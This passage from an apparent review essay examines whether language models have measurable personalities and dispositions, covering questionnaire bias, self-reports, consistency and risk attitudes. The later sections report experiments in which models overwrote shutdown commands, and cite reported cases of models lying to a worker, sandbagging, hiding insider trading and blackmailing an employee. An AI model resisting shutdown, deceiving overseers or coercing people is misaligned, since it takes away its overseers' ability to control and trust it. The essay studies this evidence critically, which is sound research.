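More capable models showed less bias, but the trend was uneven. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and not significantly for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their median bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are outside the human range. They base this partly on a comparison with the average of all the people, which makes the models look worse because individual people's opposite leanings cancel out in the average. The best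 models look only moderately worse than individual people.

The 81–90% is a share of the differences between models, so it leaves out anything that all models have in common. If every model were equally and thoroughly honest, an honesty scale would show no trait differences, and bias would account for 100% of any remaining variation. Most models here sat near the midpoint of each trait, so this did not happen, but it could easily happen with a tendency that every developer trains for.

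Meyer and colleagues considered whether post-training explains the bias. A tendency to please users should make models agree too much, but some models leaned towards disagreement. A tendency to give flattering self-descriptions should make a model describe itself as agreeable and not neurotic. Those answers depend on the content of the questions, so this tendency would change θ but not b. The equation therefore can't separate a learned self-description from a genuine trait, because both affect θ.

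The paper's title correctly describes the profiles as an artifact, but the bias is fairly stable. Within one type of instrument, each model's bias kept its direction and size. A stable leaning towards the upper end of a scale is a disposition, though not neuroticism, and it may matter to anyone who uses the model to grade essays from 1 to 5.

### The case for valid measurement

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* presented the result as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots. The preprint, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), makes the narrower claim that personality measurements are reliable and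 valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations", and that the evidence is stronger for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions.

Before each item, the researchers gave the model a short description to match. Discover Magazine's *How to Measure The Personality of Your AI System* reproduces one, about someone who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father, has a mother in banking and works in an animal shelter. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), the researchers varied these descriptions to check whether the scores were valid.

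The respondents in this study were characters, many of them played by the same model, whereas Meyer and colleagues' respondents were 56 models without an assigned character, so both results can be true. Suppose a model rates "I like to go to parties" 5 when playing a nightclub promoter and 1 when playing a recluse, and reverses its ratings for "I prefer to stay at home". Its scores then follow the content of the items and vary with the character, as a valid test requires. The results would show that the model can work out how such people fill in questionnaires, but not how its default assistant character differs from another company's.

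Validating a questionnaire on assigned characters is enough for some purposes. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which builds simulated social networks out of language models, uses a questionnaire to check that each simulated member has taken on its assigned personality, and explicitly claims no more for the measure. But someone choosing a model to advise patients needs to know the model's default character, and validation on assigned characters is little help with that.

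Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, go further and reject such tests altogether. Psychologists calibrate their tests on a particular population of people, and nobody has shown that the scores mean the same thing for a language model. It is unclear, for example, what a model without a body is reporting when it agrees that it likes parties. But this objection does not settle whether models lack stable differences or human questionnaires are a bad way to find them.

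### Individuality without broad traits

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences without a personality questionnaire. They had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, exciting, concrete or moral the thing is, and whether the word has masculine or feminine associations. Each model rated each word five times at temperature 1, which produced 74.9 million ratings. For each scale they split the rating that model j gives word i on attempt k into five parts:

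y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

The overall average is μ. The term τ_i is how far all the models together place this word above or below that average, β_j is how far this model's ratings are above or below the other models' in general, and ε_ijk is the variation between repeated attempts. What remains is ι_ij, this model's particular reaction to this word. (Kriegmair and Wulff label τ "trait", although it belongs to the word. It has nothing to do with Meyer and colleagues' θ.)

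On average, τ accounted for 32.1% of the variance and ι for 16.9%, which leaves about half for general leanings and random variation. ι's share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness, on which the models largely agreed, to 34.0% for gender associations. It stayed below 0.033% in simulated data without the reactions that ι measures. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other 13 scales than from those of other models, by a factor of 1.74 to 3.43 depending on the model.

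Wulff is an author of both papers, but they measure different things, which is why Meyer and colleagues find little but bias and Kriegmair and Wulff find individuality. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, θ is one number per model and trait, an average over dozens of items. The equation has no term for a model's special reaction to a single item, so that reaction counts as noise. Kriegmair and Wulff's ι is that reaction after they remove the model's average. Suppose one model rates "knife" 7 and "wedding" 3 for excitement, and another model does the opposite. Both average 5, so comparing averages shows no difference, even though the models disagree about both words.

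The word ratings aren't good evidence of broad traits either. They have no reverse-keyed version, so a model that found the world immoral would look the same as one that preferred low numbers, and β would absorb both. Together, the two papers suggest that models differ more in how they respond to particular things than in general traits. If so, an adjective like "agreeable" summarises a model poorly, much as an average rate of misbehaviour does for a model that misbehaves in a single setting. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these responses predict anything a model does outside the rating task.

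### Do self-reports predict conduct?

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' self-reports with their behavior. They first tested six base models and their post-trained versions. After post-training, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their scores varied less from run to run. Either a change of character or a newly learned self-description could explain these results.

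Han and colleagues then gave twelve post-trained models tasks that psychologists link to personality in people. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. In a test of social bias, it paired names typical of different groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. In a test of honesty, it stated its confidence in its factual answers when it gave them and again when it reviewed them. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after a user stated the opposite opinion.

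Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human direction in 64% of cases, GPT-4o in 68% and the largest Qwen model in 82%, but only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

These figures understate how well self-reports could predict behaviour. Han and colleagues scored a model by whether its self-reported traits were associated with the same behaviours as in people. If agreeable people are sycophantic and a model that reports being agreeable is not, the model may still have described itself correctly, because traits and behaviours may be related differently in models. Also, each result for a single model rests on 27 runs per condition, which differ only in general-purpose prompt, temperature and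 chance. If the model gives nearly the same self-report every time, there is too little variation in its self-reports to predict differences in its behaviour.

Their experiment with assigned characters avoids both problems, because it changes the self-report on purpose. The results show that an instruction can change a model's self-report while barely changing its choices. A prompt describing an agreeable character sharply raised self-reported agreeableness, by about 3.6 to 4.4 on the scale of their regression. Its effect on sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 depending on the prompt's style, and for one style it was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. A prompt for self-control changed the questionnaire answers but not the risks taken in the card game.

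This is hard to reconcile with the work of Serapio-García and colleagues. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that the traits they measured did predict how models performed on later tasks. The difference probably comes from the choice of task, since they were interested in the personality that shows in generated text. A model told to be agreeable can write warmly and still turn over just as many cards.

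### From questionnaires to advice

Another reason for a mismatch is that general statements differ greatly from laboratory games. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, reduced the difference by building the behavioural test from the questionnaire. They took 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, dropped those that a chatbot's advice could not express, such as sweating when anxious, and reworded the remaining 161 as recommendations. "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became advice that an upset person should do so.

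A language model then wrote 16 situational judgment tests for each statement. These are short requests for advice with two possible answers, one in line with the statement and one against it. In one, the user's sister has missed the deadline for repaying $500, the user needs the money for a date, and the sister has just lost her job. Three people checked whether each scenario tested its statement, and 2,357 scenarios passed. To test the reviewers, the researchers shuffled the statements and scenarios for 100 items, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

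Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and a judge model recorded which action each answer recommended. Ten people also chose an action for each scenario. When the people were evenly split, a model still usually gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time. As in Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings, but on a larger scale, models seem to have firm reactions to particular cases, and these reactions differ from one model to the next.

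The models also rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' advice in scenarios that divided people, because a model may only be following the norm where everyone agrees. Every model rated itself below 4 for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive or more assertive advice. In some cases, the more strongly a single model agreed with a statement, the less often its advice matched it.

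The impulsiveness result is less bad than it sounds, because a rating of 4 out of 7 and a rate of 50% are midpoints of unrelated scales. Someone can sincerely believe in thinking before acting and still favour acting at once in most of a set of close calls. The failure to rank the models correctly is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on where the midpoints lie.

The researchers' prompt also allowed at most two sentences and forbade recommending both options, because otherwise most models often declined to choose. A model that would normally present both sides therefore appears in the results to favor one. The test also measures how models advise users, which may differ from how they act. Grok 4 gave impulsive advice when it urged a user to book a trip to Iceland before checking their savings, but an agent with its own budget might behave differently. The researchers' later summary,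 *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026), is more careful than the paper. It reports "potential limitations" of self-reports and leaves the wider dispute unsettled.

### Models that describe what training did to them

If a model's self-reports only repeated its training text, they should not change when training alters its behaviour without giving it anything new to say about itself. Researchers can test this with a planted disposition, a tendency they deliberately train into a model so that they can check detection methods against a known answer. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making high-risk decisions or writing insecure code, and the models could then describe the behaviour without seeing any examples in the prompt (as recounted by Vaugrante, Weckauff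 and Hagendorff in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, 2026). Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness, a term that need not imply anything about consciousness.

Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether a model's description of itself also changes back when further training reverses a change in its behavior. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

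They measured behavior with 320 provocative prompts, and measured self-assessment in four ways. The model chose between two words such as "harmless" and "harmful", rated itself on a scale of agreement, gave a number, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the words. The trivia models' averages, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is worst, were as follows.

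| | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conduct | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Harmful stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The models scored close to zero before any of this training. Across all 15 versions, self-assessment correlated with conduct at 0.79. The trivia contained wrong facts but no descriptions of the model, so the models cannot have copied their self-assessments from it.

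The right-hand column is less reassuring. The full-sized model's harmful conduct fell to 0.18 after retraining, which means that the two smaller models still averaged about 0.55. But the smaller models had also gone back to describing themselves as fairly harmless, so an overseer who relied on those descriptions would have cleared them too early.

Part of this gap may arise because Vaugrante and colleagues sampled ten replies to each prompt and counted only the worst. A model that gives a harmful reply one time in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of giving at least one in ten tries. It would score badly on this measure while correctly describing itself as harmless most of the time. For a fair comparison, the self-report and the measure of behavior must cover the same conditions and the same frequency.

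The strong correlation is also compatible with Taubenfeld and colleagues' weak results. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions that training had pushed to extremes, while Taubenfeld and colleagues compared ordinary models, which differ much less. Inaccurate self-reports can still reveal large differences between models, but they can't reliably rank models that are similar.

### When a self-report is evidence

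A self-report R supports the claim that a model has disposition D only if the model would be more likely to give that report with D than without it. The strength of the support is the ratio

P(R | D) / P(R | not D)

Suppose developers train every assistant to call itself honest. Honest and dishonest models then both do so about 99% of the time. The ratio of these rates is close to 1, so the statement is almost no evidence of honesty, even when it is true. A self-report repeats training text in this sense when the model would make it regardless of its disposition.

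A model's admission that it is harmful can be much stronger evidence than a denial. In an invented example, one model in ten is harmful, and 40% of harmful models say they are harmful when asked, as do 2% of harmless ones. An admission then raises the probability that a model is harmful from 10% to 69%, while a denial lowers it only to 6.4%, because most harmful models also deny it. This asymmetry will arise wherever developers train models to describe themselves as safe. It disappears if a prompt has assigned the model an evil character, since a harmless model will then also say it is harmful.

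There is some evidence that models can have information about themselves that others lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data did. Both had access to general text about AI assistants, so that text can't explain the advantage. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But these models were specifically trained to predict themselves, and a chatbot without that training may do worse.

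Vaugrante and colleagues grant that their models may not have examined themselves at all. Training on wrong answers could have selected a malicious character, as in Marks and colleagues' account of post-training, and such a character both misbehaves and calls itself bad. The model's description of itself would still be evidence of its conduct, because the same change in the weights caused both. It would stop being evidence if later training altered only one of them, for example if a developer trained the model never to call itself harmful but did nothing about its conduct. It would also stop being evidence if the model recognised the question as a safety check and misled its overseers.

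A model's answers about specific conduct are easier to check than its answers about character. An evaluator can ask a coding agent whether it will rerun the tests after its last edit, give it fifty tasks, and count in the logs how often it does. If its forecasts are accurate, she has some reason to believe its forecast for another task of the same kind. If she asks whether it is conscientious, it will probably answer yes, and she could not show from any log that it was wrong.

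## Consistency from one situation to another

A coding agent that reruns the tests after its last edit in fifty tasks will probably do the same in the next. It is less clear whether the agent will also double-check the figures in a tax return. Calling it "careful" implies that it will, which assumes that a tendency seen in one situation extends to others.

Consistency can mean three different things. A model has repeat consistency if it gives the same answer each time it receives the identical prompt. It has wording consistency if its answer stays the same when the wording or format of a question changes but the meaning does not. A group of models has rank-order consistency if the models that are most cautious in one situation are also the most cautious in another, even if every model is more cautious with medical decisions than with financial ones.

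A system can have one of these kinds of consistency without the others. A model with an extreme response bias, which always picks the option labelled A, gives the same answer every time but reverses it when someone swaps the labels. A model that recommends surgery in 60% of runs, whatever the wording, has poor repeat consistency, though its rate is stable. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's expressed values as distributions because answers vary widely under repeated queries, but it still reports a stable core of values in advanced models. Ten identical models could each be perfectly consistent, but there would be no rank order among them to preserve.

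### Traits and situations

Psychologists have long disputed whether traits or situations explain people's behaviour. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that people's behaviour in one situation correlates only weakly with their behaviour in another, often at 0.3 or less. A child who cheats in a spelling test may well hand in a lost purse. Situationists, who doubt that traits explain much, also point to experiments in which trivial circumstances changed how people treated others. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) mentions two, in which pleasant smells, such as that of cinnamon rolls, made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics of situationism either question the experiments or reply that a trait can include sensitivity to circumstances.

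Seymour Epstein instead replied that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as a single question makes a poor exam, but that averages over many occasions are stable. Later work accommodated both views. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), Fleeson proposed in 2001 that each person has a characteristic distribution of behaviour, and that the situation largely determines which part of it shows at a given moment. In his data, stable differences between people typically accounted for 20% to 40% of the variation in how they expressed the Big Five traits.

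Much of this carries over to models. A psychologist has trouble separating chance from the effect of the situation because she cannot put the same person through the same moment twice. An evaluator can send a model the same prompt a thousand times and estimate almost exactly how often it behaves a given way in that situation, but she learns nothing from those runs about other situations. Epstein's argument requires many different situations, and prompts can vary a model's situation more than a person's life varies, even by giving the model another character to play. There are also far fewer models than people to compare, and many models are closely related.

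### How much averaging helps

Suppose evaluators score many models in many situations, and the scores from any two situations correlate at r across the models. They then average each model's scores over k situations. The reliability of this average is its expected correlation with the average over k new situations of the same sort. The Spearman–Brown formula gives it as

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between situations, r, is 0.2, an average over ten situations has a reliability of 2/2.8, or 0.71, and an average over twenty has a reliability of 4/4.8, or 0.83. Averaging tends to cancel the effects peculiar to each situation and preserve the tendencies a model shows in all of them. Mischel's claim that one situation is a poor guide to another is therefore compatible with Epstein's claim that averages are stable.

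A reliable average still predicts a single case poorly. Its correlation with the score in one new situation is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

This correlation is 0.38 for ten situations and 0.41 for twenty, and it cannot rise above √r, about 0.45, however many situations are averaged, because averaging removes the peculiarities of the situations already tested but not those of the next one. If scores are normally distributed, a model that is more cautious than another on average over twenty situations will be the more cautious of the two in a new situation only about 63% of the time. The average is useful to a hospital choosing a model for thousands of varied decisions, but it is a weak guide to which model would be more cautious with a particular patient.

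### The mechanic and the customer

Some answers change even when the situation barely changes. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave five open models sentences in which a mechanic calls a customer to say that "BLANK had completed the repair". The model had to replace BLANK with "he" or "she", and nothing in the sentence indicated the mechanic's gender. The researchers then added a sentence before it in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" or "his" car will be ready in the morning. The customer's gender is not evidence of the mechanic's, so the added sentence should not affect the model's choice.

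They adapted 360 such templates from the WinoPron Schemas collection and offered the two pronouns in both orders. The added sentence changed the answers of all five models. Without it, four of the models tended to follow people's ratings of how feminine each role is. Most of these correlations weakened or vanished when the sentence was added, and the other person's pronoun then predicted the model's choice better than the stereotype did. Unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had smaller effects.

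A habit of copying the last pronoun could produce shifts like these. To test whether this was the whole explanation, Kumar and colleagues used Contextuality-by-Default, a method that allows for how each context shifts the overall rate of each answer, then tests whether any dependence on context remains. Some remained in 19% of sentence pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B and 52% for Phi-4, with the other three models in between. The researchers conclude that in these cases a model has no fixed gender bias for the context to strengthen or weaken, and that the bias arises afresh in each context. The share of pairs also depended on the order of the options. For GPT OSS 20B, it was more than a quarter with the masculine pronoun first and 3% with the feminine first.

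This result is good evidence against using a bias score from isolated sentences to predict what a model will write in a conversation. It is weaker evidence that the models lack dispositions, because the way a model's choice of pronoun depends on the preceding pronoun may itself be stable. The templates were designed to favour neither answer, so a small change in context was especially likely to change the model's choice. All five models were small, and Kumar and colleagues did not compare them with people, who might be inconsistent in the same way.

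### Risk in three settings

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found more stability across three very different tasks. Six models steered a drone past obstacles in an unpredictable wind, assigned levels of urgency to simulated patients, and divided money among three assets of low, medium and high volatility. Each model did every task 100 times.

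The models also rated the danger from 0 to 100, separately from their choices. These ratings distinguish a model that underestimates a risk from one that rates it high and takes it anyway. A regression then estimated each model's choice, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), at every level of perceived danger. The average of these estimates over all levels was the model's risk attitude. The table ranks the models by risk attitude, with triage and finance in one column because their rankings were the same.

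| Rank | Drone | Triage and finance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most cautious) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 (most aggressive) | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

Five of the models rank in the same order every time. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, and it is 1 when they are identical. Sun and colleagues report a W of 1.00 without Grok 4. With Grok 4 included, the W calculated from the ranks in the table is 0.62.

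Luck is not a plausible explanation for five of the six models keeping the same order in all three tasks, even though dropping an exception after seeing the results usually makes a finding suspect. If the rankings were random, the chance that at least one group of five would keep the same order is at most one in 2,400. The exception, Grok 4, still matters in practice, because a company that had tested these models only on triage and finance would have chosen it as the safest drone pilot when it was the most reckless of the six.

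Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The models fell in a narrow band compared with 100 people who did the same tasks, so a stable order may reflect only small differences. The models did not keep their order on a second measure, how sharply their choices responded to rising danger. The drone task may also partly measure skill. It counts moves up or down in the wind as caution and moves towards the goal as aggression, so a model that is bad at finding a path could look cautious.

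The models also differed in how consistently they responded to identical conditions. When Sun and colleagues ran each condition 30 times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost the same danger ratings every time, while Qwen3 Max's ratings in the drone task had a standard deviation of about half their mean. Qwen3 Max still kept its place among the five models, since an average over many trials can be steady even when individual trials vary.

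### Beliefs and choices

Separating a model's estimates of what is likely from its decisions also lets researchers check whether its answers about a single case are consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision.

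Many of the decisions came in three equivalent versions. One told the model to recommend screening if the chance of disease was at least 20%. Another said that missing a case was four times as costly as screening a healthy patient, and the third offered a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. Someone who simply maximises the expected result should say yes to all three at the same probability, 20%. Smolin and Wilder modelled the answers as

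logit P(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where z is the model's degree of belief, τ is the threshold that the question implies, and logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)). The constants α and β are the same for all three versions. A model with a belief of 25% should therefore usually say yes at a threshold of 20% and no at 33%, however the question puts it.

Nobody can observe z, so the researchers inferred it from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. For the most capable models, they remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two versions of the decision, or to two domains, and tested it on the third. Weaker models were less predictable. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, an effect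 largely absent in the strongest models.

These results on consistency across wordings are compatible with the pronoun experiment. A patient's age and medical history give a competent model a reason to answer every version the same way, while Kumar and colleagues' sentences gave the models no reason to prefer either pronoun. Some of the coherence therefore reflects the ability to read the evidence correctly and follow the stated rule, and doesn't show that a model has a broad trait such as caution.

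Smolin and Wilder also looked at why repeated runs differ. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, then sampled five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. An average over many runs may therefore misdescribe what the model will do after a particular piece of reasoning.

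### Do models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a much broader claim, that large models have coherent value systems. They drew pairs from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made 23 models choose A or B. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out response bias. They then gave every outcome x a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the choices with

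P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference between two utilities into a probability, so equal utilities give 50%. If the formula fits well, a single utility scale accounts for the choices. The formula fitted larger models' choices better, and those models also had fewer preference cycles, such as choosing a kayak over a horse, a horse over a flat and a flat over a kayak. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples of options, but the largest models had them in under 1%.

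GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels and prompts with typing errors. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. This is substantial evidence that the preferences stay consistent when the wording changes. But a lack of cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, only shows that the choices fit some scale, which could be how cheerful the descriptions of the outcomes sound.

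In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o's choices between options A and B suggested that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of countries with answer scales instead. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair.

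Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often moved the results by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. The models' preferences shifted when they had to give reasons first, or to answer as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. The survey results are cleaner evidence that models are inconsistent across wordings, because giving reasons also changes how a model reaches its answer, and a role assigns it a character.

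A neutral answer can be a disposition even if it is a product of training. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, defends forced choices on the ground that developers train models to avoid open value judgements, which can hide a leaning. That may be true of GPT-4o, but GPT-4o may also be disposed to treat lives as equal when it can say so, and to favour some countries when it can't. The forced choice matters more for an agent that has to decide where to send the only ambulance, while the neutral answer is the better guide for a chatbot that is free to call two lives equally valuable.

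The ten-to-one ratio may also exaggerate how strongly GPT-4o favours one country. Mazeika and colleagues describe the utility of N lives in country X as

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). If the two values of b differ by 0.46, the exchange rate is 1.6 when a is 1, but 10 when a is 0.2. A slight preference between countries can therefore appear as a large exchange rate if the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives.

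*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests this general kind of sensitivity by varying the statements that models compare and checking whether their preferences change in a consistent direction. For example, a model that prefers a small donation to none should not prefer none to a larger donation. The study finds models substantially less coherent than earlier work suggested, and recommends scepticism about "emergent values" until models pass nearly all such checks. That standard is very strict for systems that sample their answers at random, since chance alone will sometimes reverse a preference between two nearly equal options. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows for such reversals, so a model's choices can fit it well even if the model fails the stricter test.

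### Cautious in medicine, reckless in finance

If a model tells doctors to order every test but advises a pensioner to put her savings into a single start-up, it may have no trait of caution, or it may have one that covers only medicine.

A reliable caution score doesn't show that models have a general trait of caution. Suppose evaluators test a group of models on ten medical and ten financial cases. Scores correlate at 0.5 between any two medical cases and between any two financial ones, but at zero between a medical case and a financial one. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.24, which gives the twenty-case average a reliability of 0.86 by the Spearman–Brown formula. That reliability is high even though a model's caution in medicine doesn't predict its caution in finance. The models differ in two narrow traits, medical caution and financial caution. If the medical scores had not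 correlated with each other either, there would be no sign of even a narrow trait in medicine.

The evaluator can try the model on new medical cases, with different illnesses and answer formats. If it remains cautious, "cautious in medicine" describes a real but limited disposition. But if it orders every test for chest pain and dismisses the symptoms of a stroke, the phrase only summarises the cases she happened to try first.

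Something other than the medical subject may also explain the model's caution. Sun and colleagues' triage task penalised missing a serious case more than raising a false alarm. A model with a single, broad disposition to respond to the penalties it faces could look cautious under such rules and bold in an investment task without them. The medical prompts might also contain more signs that the model is being tested. The evaluator can learn more from cases that mix the two subjects. If the model becomes careful with the pensioner's savings once it learns that she needs them for an operation, its caution probably concerns harm to people, and it would probably also be careful with money that someone needs for rent.

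## Finding what causes a behaviour

The evaluator changes one feature of the situation, adding that the pensioner needs her savings for an operation, and sees whether the model's caution changes too. The same approach helps when a model does something alarming and nobody knows why.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment, reported in 2025, in which language models were asked to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

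Sabotage by models in a scenario could have at least three explanations. The models may have a general motive, such as a wish to survive. They may have a narrow habit, such as removing whatever gets in the way of a task. Or the scenario may have produced the act, for example by containing contradictory instructions or by making sabotage look like the expected next step in a story.

These explanations predict different behaviour in other situations. A model disposed to preserve itself might copy its weights to another computer when it learns that a successor is ready. A model disposed to clear obstacles has no reason to do that, but it might disable a virus scanner that slows down its work. If the scenario caused the behaviour, the model may do neither in ordinary use.

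### Which instruction took priority?

In the maths experiment, the user wanted the model to solve the problems and submit its answers, but also to accept a shutdown that would stop it from submitting them. A capable model can detect this conflict, and the instructions didn't make clear which request took priority.

A later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro tested whether this explained the resistance. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately did what the shutdown required.

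| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance mention, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

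The 7% figure overstates how common resistance was, because the researchers also counted a model as non-compliant if it paused to save its work or read a file. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. A model that complies in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which is far below 93%.

The last two rows are evidence against a strong wish to survive. A model with that wish should resist deletion more than an ordinary shutdown, and it should still resist after finishing its task. Gemini also often considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which suggests it was unsure what the user wanted.

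But the results don't prove that the models were merely confused. A model might have understood that staying on would help it finish the task, but followed the clearer instructions because it gave more weight to an explicit order to shut down. This possibility matters because, according to the instrumental convergence argument, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on, acquire resources and avoid interference. A model with no wish to survive could therefore still resist shutdown whenever it had unfinished work.

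People who favour the confusion explanation can reply that this kind of resistance to shutdown is easy to prevent, because one sentence in the prompt stopped it. Their opponents can answer that the sentence was specifically about shutdown, and that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. The wording also mattered, since another team's clarified instructions made resistance less common but didn't eliminate it.

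### Chimps and desserts

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use the shutdown experiment in a broader criticism of research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with people's intentions. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her trainers never worked out how often she would produce such an apt combination by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

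Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the evidence for scheming is anecdotal, that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, and that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also object to language that credits models with intentions the experiments haven't established. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test that keeps out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did so, which may only show that models follow instructions.

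One simple control proposed for the shutdown experiment is to instruct a model to recommend dessert A while telling it that dessert B is better. If the model sometimes recommends A and sometimes B, its behaviour is formally the same as that of a model that sometimes finishes its maths and sometimes shuts down, but nobody would call the dessert model a threat to humanity.

This control would be worth running. If models disobeyed just as often about desserts, the shutdown result would not be evidence of a wish to survive. It would still be worrying, because the models would have overwritten a shutdown command, even if only out of confusion. If they disobeyed much more often about shutdown, something about shutdown would need explaining, although the cause could be stories about rogue AIs in their training text.

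Many of the researchers whom Summerfield and colleagues criticise could reply that they never claimed to measure how often models misbehave. In one study, a model managing a stock portfolio under pressure to make money traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers call the result an "existence proof" and decline to say how likely such conduct is in practice. A single case refutes the claim that safety training always prevents this kind of deception, and it gives developers a specific problem to fix.

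The reply is sound, but it supports only the claim that the act is possible and doesn't establish the motive. Summerfield and colleagues also discuss a study in which a model blackmailed an employee after learning of his affair. They report that, according to the study's supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The blackmail shows what the model can do in that situation, but it is little evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

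### Circular analysis

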